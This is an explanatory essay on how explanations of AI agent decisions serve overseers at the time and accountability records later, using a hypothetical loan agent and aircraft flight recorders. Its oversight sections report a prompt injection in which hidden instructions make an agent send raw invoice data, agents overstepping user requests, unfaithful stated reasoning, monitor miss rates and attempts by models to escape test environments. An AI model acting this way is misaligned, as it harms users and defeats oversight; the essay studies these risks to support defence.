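# Explanations of AI decisions kept as records for later accountability, compared with explanations for understanding at the time

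## What separates an explanation for now from a record for later?

A supervisor wants the reasons for an AI system's decision while there is still time to step in. A regulator, a court or the person affected may want them months or years later, when the decision has had its effects and someone has to answer for it. Organisations often expect one text to serve both purposes, but a text that serves one well can fail at the other.

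In a hypothetical case, a bank uses an AI agent to handle applications for small business loans. One morning a self-employed plumber applies for €15,000 to replace a van. The agent fetches a credit report, requests six months of statements from the bank's account system, and calculates an average monthly income of €2,083. Bank policy requires €2,200 for a loan of this size, so the agent refuses the loan. It sends the officer on duty a two-line message that income is below the minimum for this amount and credit history is clean. The officer can overrule the refusal until the letter goes out at five o'clock. The message does not mention that the account system returned only five months of statements. The agent divided the total income of €12,500 by six. Had it divided by five, the average would have been €2,500 and the plumber would have qualified.

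The officer has perhaps a minute for this file and needs to know whether the refusal should stand. The words "based on five months of statements" would have been enough for her to catch the mistake. Fourteen months later, a regulator looking into complaints from self-employed applicants asks the bank about the same refusal. The regulator wants to know what data the agent had, which version of the policy was in force, what the officer had on her screen, whether she looked at it, and who is responsible for the division by six. The sentence about five months only gives the regulator a place to start, and the regulator will want the account system's actual reply.

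An *agent* here is an AI model that acts through tools, such as searches, payments, messages or code, over many steps. Its *overseer* is the person or automated monitor responsible for those actions while someone can still stop or change them. The software around the model usually logs a *trace*, which is the sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and results. The model also works through the task in writing before and between its actions. This text is its *stated reasoning*, better known as chain of thought, and it is not always kept. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a structured format for agents to record their reasons, notes that systems discard a chain of thought after producing the answer.

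The message to the officer is a *decision-time explanation*, an account the agent produces when it acts, giving the reasons for the action. It is also a *live explanation* because it is meant to help the overseer decide now. An *accountability record* is material that someone fixes at decision time and keeps so that others can later establish what happened, why, and who is responsible. For the plumber's loan, it might include the account system's reply, the policy version, the message, and what the officer did in response. If the bank has kept no such record, it can still ask the agent to explain the refusal when the regulator's letter arrives. This produces a *retrospective account*, which a model, quite possibly a newer one, writes 14 months after the event from whatever information is available.

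*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) finds that American hospital accreditation, the EU's AI Act and content moderation all require the explanation to record the reasoning as it occurred, not summarize it afterwards. The paper also rejects audit trails assembled later from logs, which seems too strict. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) treats reconstruction from surviving evidence as the standard way to establish accountability, though an investigator cannot add details that nobody captured at the time. A timeline that the regulator builds in month 14 can still consist of entries made on the morning itself, whereas a fresh explanation that the agent writes in month 14 consists of content produced after the fact.

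### Answering to someone

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability more narrowly than the openness or good conduct people often mean by it. He describes a relationship between an *actor* and a *forum*, such as a court, an audit office, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from fines to bad publicity. The forum need not impose any consequences, but for Bovens the possibility of them distinguishes accountability from merely providing information. By this definition, a bank that published all its refusals would not yet be accountable for them, because publication does not guarantee that any particular body will examine them.

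Records are a means to this end. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which applies Bovens's model to record-keeping, accepts that any kind of record can support accountability, as long as it helps an actor give an account to a forum. A log does not support accountability if nobody can demand it and nobody will judge it.

Monitoring and debugging use the same logs for other purposes. Monitoring is meant to detect trouble. An engineer debugging the loan agent wants to find and repair the step that divides by six, and can do so without learning who approved the policy or whether the officer read her messages. Operators of agents often have dashboards that display what the system is doing, but Nian and colleagues argue that these are not enough for an audit, because they only let an operator see that something happened. An auditor also has to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy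 and who was responsible, and the paper sets out five conditions that the evidence must meet before anyone can do so. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for running many agents together, similarly distinguishes a log, which is simply software output, from an audit record, which has requirements for retention, access and integrity.

Timing also separates accountability from monitoring, though less cleanly. Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, and *An Interactionist View of Accountability* agrees that it basically takes place after the event, even where a forum monitors the conduct as it happens. The loan officer fits this scheme awkwardly. She can ask for reasons and block the refusal, and Bovens counts a veto among the consequences that an actor may face, but the loan agent she is questioning is not an actor that can answer for itself. Kun (2025),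 in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that people too often cannot question today's AI or discuss its conduct with it, let alone sanction it. The point about sanctions is the stronger part of that argument, because an officer can now type a question to an agent and get a fluent reply, but a fine has no effect on a loan agent. *Follow the Norm* (2026), which deals with the reasons that models give for their outputs, also denies that AI systems are persons with moral standing, and warns that users increasingly treat them as accountable persons anyway.

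Some person or organisation must therefore answer in the agent's place. For the plumber's loan, the candidates include the bank, the officer, the manager who set the policy and the company that supplied the agent. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, and notes that courts and regulators often avoid it by holding the whole organisation to account. The officer who receives the agent's explanation in the morning may be one of the people who have to explain themselves 14 months later. *AOS* accordingly treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. The record should include who approved the action, what authority and information they had, what they decided and when.

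### Testimony and by-product

Such a record contains both *testimony*, a statement addressed to a reader who is meant to believe it, and *causal by-products*, traces that events leave behind, such as a sensor reading or the log entry for a tool call. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the contrast with an ice cream shop. A fingerprint in the shop is evidence that the person who left it was there, whatever that person wanted. A friend's assurance that the shop is open is a reason to believe it only because the friend intended it to be, since nobody can assure another person of something by accident. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that an assurance has force because the speaker openly takes responsibility for the truth of the statement, which gives the listener a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence.

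In the loan file, the account system's reply with its five statements is a by-product that nobody composed to persuade a regulator. By itself, it shows only that this data arrived at a certain minute, not why the agent divided by six. The message to the officer has the form of testimony, but a record's form can mislead. If the agent writes its own log, an entry such as "checked six months of statements" looks like an instrument reading but is a claim by the system under examination. Much therefore depends on *custody*, meaning who holds a record and who can write to it, read it or delete it.

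Stated reasoning lies between the two. It resembles a by-product because the model produces it while working, and later steps of the work can use it. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) explains that the system appends each generated piece of text to what the model has already written, and the model's later computation takes the whole as input. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this to a person thinking out loud. If the loan agent wrote "six months, €12,500" before it calculated, the next step could use the six.

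But a model's next step may not depend on its written reasoning. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, found signs that written reasoning shapes the outcome in hard cases but not in easy ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) concludes that if right answers often come with invalid reasoning, the text does not give an outside reader straightforward evidence of how the model reached them.

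Stated reasoning resembles testimony in that it comes in ready-made sentences and appears to give reasons, but it lacks the speaker Moran requires, one who takes responsibility for the truth of those sentences. An organisation can take on that responsibility later. Once the bank copies the agent's reason into the refusal letter, the bank itself is telling the plumber why it turned him down, and a regulator can hold the bank to that reason.

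### The two uses compared

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation names the factors that actually produced the decision. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US standards agency NIST, calls a closely related property explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from the accuracy of the decision. An explanation can describe a bad decision correctly, and the loan officer needs one that does. The report also distinguishes explanation accuracy from being understandable, because the two can conflict. A tornado warning gives almost no reasons, and its brevity lets many people act quickly. Someone debugging a system may want a long account of its internal steps and have the time to study it.

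*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes that different people should get different views of the same action. A user would see the consequential steps and the current state. An auditor would see policy and model versions, credentials and overrides. The person affected would see only the action that concerns them, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the available remedy.

Protection against alteration matters mostly for people who read the record later. *Tamper evidence* lets them detect a change to the record, while *tamper resistance* makes the record hard to change.

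| | Live explanation | Accountability record |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The overseer, who knows the case and can still change the outcome | A regulator, court, investigator or customer, usually new to the case |
| Deadline | Before the action takes effect (five o'clock, for the loan) | Capture at decision time; reading may come months or years later |
| Length | Short enough for a person to use in the time available | As long as later questions may require |
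| Faithfulness needed | High for any factor that could change the overseer's mind | High for every factor that bears on compliance or blame, with support beyond the agent's own statements |
| Completeness needed | Limited: details that could not affect the decision can go | High: one missing field can leave a question without an answer |
| Protection against alteration | Modest: the message must arrive intact | Strong: the people who hold the record may have reason to change it |
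| What counts as failure | The overseer lets a wrong action through or stops a right one | Nobody can establish what happened or who answers for it, or an inquiry gets it wrong |

### Two hard cases

Suppose a program reads each line of an agent's log one second after the software writes it, and can halt the agent. The line looks like part of a record, but the program uses it to oversee the agent as it runs. Nian and colleagues describe a similar tool, Aegis, that acts slightly earlier. It intercepts each tool call before execution, checks it against policy, and then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. It also writes a signed entry that auditors can use later. This process added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, though the attacks were curated and the researchers were testing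 their own tool.

One line of a log can thus serve both purposes, and which one it serves depends on what its reader can still do, not on anything in the file. A delay of one second leaves time to act on a letter that goes out at five o'clock, but not on a payment that has already settled, where the program can protect only the next payment. The case also shows that the table's entry for length applies only to human readers. Live explanations are short because a loan officer has time for two lines, whereas a program can read a whole trace. A log that is enough for the program may still not be enough for the regulator. The Aegis entries, for example, identify the component that made a call, but not the full chain of delegation behind it.

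The opposite difficulty arises when the plumber sues and the bank produces the two-line message the agent wrote for the officer, to show that the refusal had a reason. The judge is in effect overhearing that message. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which Evelyn overhears a friend telling someone else that the ice cream shop is open. The friend has given Evelyn no assurance, but it is hard to see why her belief should be less justified than the other listener's. By that reasoning, the judge can learn whatever the officer could from the message. But in the example, both listeners have the same background information and no reason for doubt. The judge does not know the file as the officer did, and the lawsuit is a reason for doubt.

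The message shows what the officer had in front of her that morning, provided the bank can demonstrate that nobody has edited it since. It is much weaker evidence of why the agent refused, because it includes the comparison with the minimum income but doesn't mention the missing month that made the income figure wrong.

It also would not settle whether the bank had proper oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record of an agent's run can be used to answer certain legal questions of fact only if it sorts events into the categories that the law uses and preserves the relation on which the answer depends, such as authority, derivation or validity at a given time. The paper does not claim that these two features are sufficient. If the court asks whether someone with the power to overrule the refusal reviewed it in time, the record needs an entry that marks the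 officer's action as a review, along with evidence that she held that power and acted before five o'clock. The two-line message contains none of this, but the bank should still keep it in the accountability record, with the account system's reply and the log of what the officer did.

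## What does an overseer need from an explanation while the decision is still open?

An overseer looking at a pending action can let it go ahead, stop it, or look further before deciding. In her minute with the plumber's file, the loan officer can read a short message but not months of bank statements. Looking further takes time away from other files, so it is worth doing only when the chance that the refusal is wrong, multiplied by the harm a wrong refusal would do, exceeds the benefit of spending that time on the other files.

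So a live explanation has to be short, because time spent reading comes out of the time for checking. It should include facts that could change what the officer does, such as the missing statement, and leave out the plumber's clean credit history, since the agent refused on income alone. It also has to show where the agent is unsure, because an officer who receives forty equally confident refusals cannot tell which one to open. And it has to arrive early enough for the officer to respond before the action takes effect. A warning at two minutes to five is too late if the officer needs ten minutes to pull the statements.

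### Do explanations improve decisions?

Ideally, an explanation would lead people to accept more of an AI's correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. In experiments, though, explanations often lead people to accept more of both. Researchers call accepting wrong answers *overreliance*.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on questions where the AI did about as well as an unaided person. In earlier studies that seemed to show explanations helped, the AI was more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it would have raised their scores. The 1,626 participants in the new study judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and a confidence score got 89% right, compared with 84% for the AI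 alone and 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation got 88% right, which was not significantly different from 89%. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

The researchers also tried signaling doubt by adding the case for the runner-up answer to the screen when the AI's confidence was low. People followed the AI less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. To benefit from a warning, they also needed a way to work out the right answer.

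Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

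In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up on generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents gather and analyse 420 papers. The overall pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). This time, the gains over people alone were larger when the AI gave an explanation. The researchers treat this finding as exploratory because experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in other ways. Average performance can also hide overreliance, because people score higher when they agree more often with an AI that is usually right.

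In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced and gave them AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. With explanations, people made more correct decisions overall, but even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, less than the 75% they would have scored by always following the advice. Showing some participants what the AI had concluded separately from the photographs and from the specifications made them less likely to override wrong advice.

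In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 320 people predicted incomes and school results. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance without improving accuracy, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

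Explanations do sometimes help people correct an AI's errors. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 people LSAT questions and an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, while people who also saw a model's explanations got 72.5%. Those who saw explanations corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5% for those who didn't. On visual puzzles, the same researchers found no such benefit. Seeing the AI's answer raised the accuracy of 27 people from 37.0% to 49.8%. Then seeing an explanation left their accuracy at 48.8% but made them more confident.

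The difference may arise because readers can check an argument about an LSAT passage against the passage itself, while a verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to test. This cannot be the whole reason, because explanations written by experts for the LSAT questions produced only 55.5%. Each group had just 20 people.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports a positive result. It used data on real human decisions to train a model to write more useful explanations. People correctly identified 60.8% of AI-generated texts with these explanations, compared with at most 50% with any of five ordinary kinds.

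People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking the decision. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed that explanations drew people's attention away from the shift plan they were deciding on, while they accepted as much advice as before. The loan officer's message makes it easy to make the same mistake, because "Income is below the minimum" states a conclusion without the figures she needs to check it. A message of about the same length, "€12,500 divided by six; five statements received", would let her find the error with mental arithmetic.

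### How much of the trace to show

In principle, an overseer who had the full trace could check everything. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* with 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

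Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
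| The same facts as the full log, arranged around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers did much better with the full log than with a bare description, but the log took more than twice as long to read and they still approved about a third of the unsafe requests. The screen arranged around consequences said in one sentence that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. Reviewers could open the log entries behind that sentence. They decided faster than with the full log and approved fewer unsafe requests, but the adjusted difference in approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the summary might have made no difference to safety. These workflows also had at most 12 steps, and many real traces are far longer.

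In the small studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people supervising an agent that used a web browser had trouble with the length of its trace. They found it wordy and missed small errors that mattered. One participant read in the trace that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held two. The researchers then built a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with 12 people, the display helped them find errors faster (g = −0.65 for time) but barely changed their accuracy (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

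The plumber's full trace would put the loan officer in a similar position. It would contain the credit report, the lending policy, the calculation and perhaps several hundred bank transactions. All the evidence of the mistake would be there, but the decisive fact is that a sixth statement failed to arrive, and the log would have no entry for that unless the software reported the gap. Otherwise, the officer would need a reason to count the statements herself.

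### Approval by habit

Many agents show the overseer much less information than a log contains when they ask for permission. A coding agent, for example, may show the next command and wait for a click. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the AI developer's coding agent, describes the resulting *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

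According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are probably harmless, so that figure does not prove inattention. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are willing to object to larger decisions.

In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic was evaluating its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own code, and people may be more careful with systems they depend on. But the drop over a session is consistent with fatigue.

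Asking overseers for approval less often does not necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved every action individually, while others set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had mostly chosen "ask me" and then said yes when the agent asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through under the rules.

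Poorly designed requests make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reports of file problems partly to user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

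People who actively check an AI's work may still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people work with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed faulty code when an automatic check failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect and stayed highly confident, partly because their own checks were too general to reveal it. Closer supervision can have a drawback too. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". An approval therefore shows that someone had a chance to stop an action, but it is weak evidence that they assessed it.

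### Automated monitors

Software such as Aegis can check every action before it happens, faster than any person could. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checking is done by a *classifier*, a model that separates safe actions from risky ones. When it blocks a call, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, however, it missed 7% of attacks in adversarial tests by the safety company Apollo Research.

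A monitor can also record connections that a person would have to reconstruct. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which files an agent used to make other files and compares each proposed action with the user's instructions. It classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown, and in their tests it blocked both violations and unknowns. Each check took a median of 24 milliseconds. Across 120 runs with malicious content, one agent carried out 52 harmful actions without the monitor and six with it. The number of harmless tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. But when the monitor received incomplete logs, it caught only 63.8% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and blocking unknown actions cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

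Some monitors read the model's stated reasoning as well as its actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that outside testers continuously monitor a model's thinking, actions and network activity, and end the exercise if the model exceeds its permitted scope. The reasoning can reveal a plan before the model makes any tool call, but it may also persuade the monitor. For its own tests, Anthropic introduced a classifier that detects attempts to escape the testing environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, when it was too late to stop anything.

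People still have to respond sensibly to the alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

A very simple monitor would have been enough for the plumber's loan. It could have compared the number of statements the agent requested with the number the agent received, held the refusal letter, and alerted the officer that a statement was missing. She could then have found out why, which the monitor might not have been able to do. But someone at the bank would have had to build that check or use a more general monitor that could detect the missing statement.

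### What a good message leaves out

Suppose the officer gets the better message that morning, with the division by six and the five statements. She can still read it in the minute she has, and it shows her where to look. But she has to go to a meeting before she can act on it, and the letter goes out at five.

Fourteen months later, the regulator can see from this message that a statement was missing, but not why. The account system may have failed to return it, the plumber may have opened the account only five months earlier, or the agent may have lost it. The regulator also can't see whether the bank's instructions told the agent to divide by six even when a statement was missing. The officer didn't need any of this to see that she should hold the letter, and including it would have made the message slower to read.

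The officer had to decide about only one plumber, but the regulator also wants to know whether the bank treated self-employed applicants unfairly. To find out, the regulator has to compare this refusal with hundreds of others, including cases in which nothing looked doubtful at the time. Links from the message to the underlying log, like those in Hossain and colleagues' design, would help both the officer and the regulator, provided the bank keeps the log. The log would have to include details that made no difference to the officer's choice, because nobody could know that morning which of them would matter to an inquiry.

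## What do flight recorders record, and what do they leave out?

Airliners record many readings on every flight because nobody knows at take-off which ones an accident investigator might want. A *flight data recorder* stores measurements of the aircraft, and a *cockpit voice recorder* stores the sound in the cockpit. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) dates the first data recorders on larger aircraft to 1958. The early ones logged little more than the time, navigation data, the position of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones log more than 1,000 parameters, including the state of individual components and the heading, speed and altitude selected on the autopilot.

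A parameter is a quantity that engineers chose in advance, such as airspeed or the position of a fuel switch. The flight data recorder samples it at a fixed rate, whether or not anything interesting is happening. The voice recorder records sound from the pilots' headsets and a cockpit microphone, which also picks up alarms, switch clicks and changes in engine noise.

Both kinds of recorder keep their memory in an armoured, insulated case. Current standards require the memory to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C. If the electronics around it burn, investigators can move the memory unit to an undamaged recorder of the same model and read it there.

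The pilots write none of this. In an emergency they have no time to keep notes, and afterwards they may have reason to remember events in their own favour. They cannot add an entry to the flight data or correct a reading, so almost everything on the data recorder is a causal by-product, in the sense used earlier. The voice recording also contains statements, such as a pilot's remarks to a colleague. It is good evidence that the pilot made a remark, but not that the remark was true.

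Neither recorder contains an explanation. The data may show when a pilot pulled the nose up, but not whether the pilot had misread a display, was responding to an alarm or was following a habit from another aircraft. Investigators infer the reason by comparing the recordings with wreckage, maintenance files, radio traffic and interviews.

### Lost recordings

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely. The voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so new sound overwrote the recording of the emergency. Investigators could still interview the crew, but they could not check the crew's memories against the recorded conversation and alarms. A US law passed that May requires airliners to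 carry recorders that keep 25 hours of sound, and it allows several years to install them.

The two-hour limit worked for crashes, in which the recording usually stops with the aircraft, but not for an accident that everyone survived. A retention period has to last until someone realises that the record matters, which takes 14 months in the case of the plumber's loan. If the bank deleted its agent's traces after 90 days, the regulator's letter would arrive almost a year after they were gone.

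Both flight recorders on Jeju Air flight 2216 stopped about four minutes before it crashed, as they would if the aircraft had lost electrical power. On 29 December 2024, the Boeing 737-800 struck birds near Muan in South Korea, landed without its wheels down and ran off the runway into a concrete structure, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. The missing minutes covered the turn back to the runway and the landing, so investigators have to reconstruct the crew's last decisions from other evidence.

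A flight recorder that draws its power from the aircraft can fail in the emergency it is meant to document. An agent's log can fail in a similar way if it is stored on the same server as the agent and that server crashes.

Air India flight 171 shows why a backup recorder can matter. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025), the Boeing 787 carried two recorders, one forward and one in the tail, and each stored both flight data and sound. The tail unit depended on the aircraft's main electrical system, while the forward unit had its own power supply and could keep recording data and cockpit sound after other systems lost power. The crash damaged the tail unit's memory too badly for investigators to download it by conventional means. The forward unit was burnt and covered in soot, but its memory was in good condition and held about 49 hours of flight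 data from six flights, along with two hours of audio.

### The fuel cutoff on Air India 171

The flight left Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed into a medical college less than a minute after takeoff. The crash killed 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The Indian investigators had a recording of the critical moment, unlike those who investigated the Alaska and Jeju accidents.

The aircraft lifted off at 08:08:39 Universal Time. About three seconds later, it reached its highest recorded speed, 180 knots. Immediately afterwards, the two switches that control fuel to the engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, and the engines began to slow. According to the report, one pilot asks the other on the voice recording why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. A mayday call followed at 08:09:05.

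Without the recorder data, some of the physical evidence would have been misleading. Investigators found both thrust levers near idle in the wreckage, but the recorder showed that the levers had stayed at take-off thrust until the impact. The investigators also found both fuel switches at "run", which alone would not have shown that the fuel supply had ever stopped.

But the recordings do not establish why it stopped. The data shows that each switch changed position, but not what caused the change. The question on the voice recording presupposes that a person moved the switches. The pilot who answered may have been telling the truth, mistaken about his own action, or lying. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau also only paraphrased the exchange and did not identify which pilot said what. As Fortune (2025) pointed out, the report reached no conclusions and blamed nobody. India's Ministry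 of Civil Aviation (2025) likewise described it as a statement of the available facts.

Investigators needed evidence from outside the recorders to test for a mechanical cause. Each fuel switch has a locking feature that should prevent accidental movement. In 2018, the US aviation regulator warned that some Boeing 737s had come with the lock disengaged, and the 787 uses a similar design. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, which were voluntary. Maintenance records showed that the airline had replaced the throttle control module on this aircraft in 2019 and 2023, though not because of the fuel switches. They also showed that nobody had reported a defect in the switches since 2023.

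In July 2026, a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026). They were still examining the thrust control module (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). A sound lock makes it less likely that the switches slipped by themselves, but it does not show who moved them, if anyone did, or why.

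In mid-November, a lawyer for one of the petitioners told India's Supreme Court that the final report was still not public (Mohanty, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*). The next day, the court gave the government two more weeks to finish the investigation (IANS, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe nearing completion*). Investigators knew to the second when the fuel stopped and had a recorded conversation about it, but 17 months after the crash they had still not published why it stopped.

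### Learning kept apart from blame

Even the final report will not assign blame to the pilots, the airline or Boeing. Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which contains the international rules for accident investigation, makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau repeats this in its foreword and adds that the investigation must be separate from any judicial or administrative proceedings over blame. It also warns that using the report for anything except prevention could lead to "erroneous interpretations".

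According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), investigators ask what happened, why it happened and how to prevent it from happening again. They try to answer the second question for the whole system, including training, management decisions and regulation, because an accident usually requires several safeguards to fail together. They also need people to talk to them, and a mechanic who expects to be fired after an interview has good reason to keep quiet about a skipped check. European rules therefore allow information from major accident investigations to be used only for safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Many airlines apply the same principle internally by keeping the safety team separate from line management and not using what staff tell it for discipline.

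Voice recordings have particularly strong protection. Annex 13 requires countries to keep cockpit audio from the public. It allows other uses of protected material, such as in a trial, only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. Airspeed readings don't depend on who will see them, but pilots might speak less freely if their employer could listen to every flight, which would make the recordings less useful for safety. Such listening would also intrude on the crew.

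The protection also keeps recordings from people who want an answer. The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026) reports that, in the Air India case, the investigation bureau told the Supreme Court that Indian law places an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit voice or image recordings to the public or any external committee. The petitioners, who included the father of a pilot who died in the crash, wanted an independent investigation supervised by the court. The government offered to file the draft final report with the judges in a sealed cover. Without the recording, the father would have to rely on the bureau's paraphrase of what may have been his son's last conversation.

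An accountability record has almost the opposite purpose. Bovens's definition requires that consequences be possible, and an Annex 13 investigation deliberately excludes them from its own proceedings, though courts and regulators can still pursue blame separately. Cars carry similar recorders without this separation, and their data can be used in litigation over a crash. The bank could not credibly tell the regulator that its logs on the plumber's loan are only for learning.

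People who expect blame tend to choose their words carefully. A record meant to assign responsibility should therefore rely as far as possible on automatic entries, such as the account system's reply with its five statements. If the bank also wants the officer's candid view of how the refusal went wrong, it may have to collect that separately and promise not to use it against her.

The officer may need the accountability record to protect herself. In their survey of accident research, Winfield and colleagues describe the *moral crumple zone*, in which a human operator takes the blame for a failure they did not fully control. After a wrong refusal, it would be easy to blame the officer because she approved it. A copy of her screen that morning would show that the message had not mentioned the missing statement.

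### A black box for robots

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, which they called an *ethical black box*. They particularly had in mind robots that work among untrained people, such as those in homes and hospitals. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that fails to call for help after an elderly woman collapses. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the means to investigate.

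Winfield and colleagues published a draft standard in 2022 that turns the idea into a file format with three types of record. The first identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a responsible person, with contact details. The second is an index, which includes the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest. The third describes what the robot did, with fields for motor commands, the positions the motors reached, sensor readings, camera images, sound, text commands and the robot's replies. When the memory is full, the box overwrites the oldest records of this third type, as the Alaska Airlines recorder did.

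One field, which goes beyond anything on an aircraft, holds a code for the robot's decision and the reason for it in text. The researchers write that a box should "ideally" store reasons, but the field is optional. Every other field in the operating records is also optional, except the robot's clock time and some bookkeeping, so a box could comply with the draft's list of data without containing any sensor readings. The draft was a first version for comment, and a format for many kinds of robot can't require camera images from robots without cameras. Still, an investigator could not count on finding any particular kind of evidence in a compliant box.

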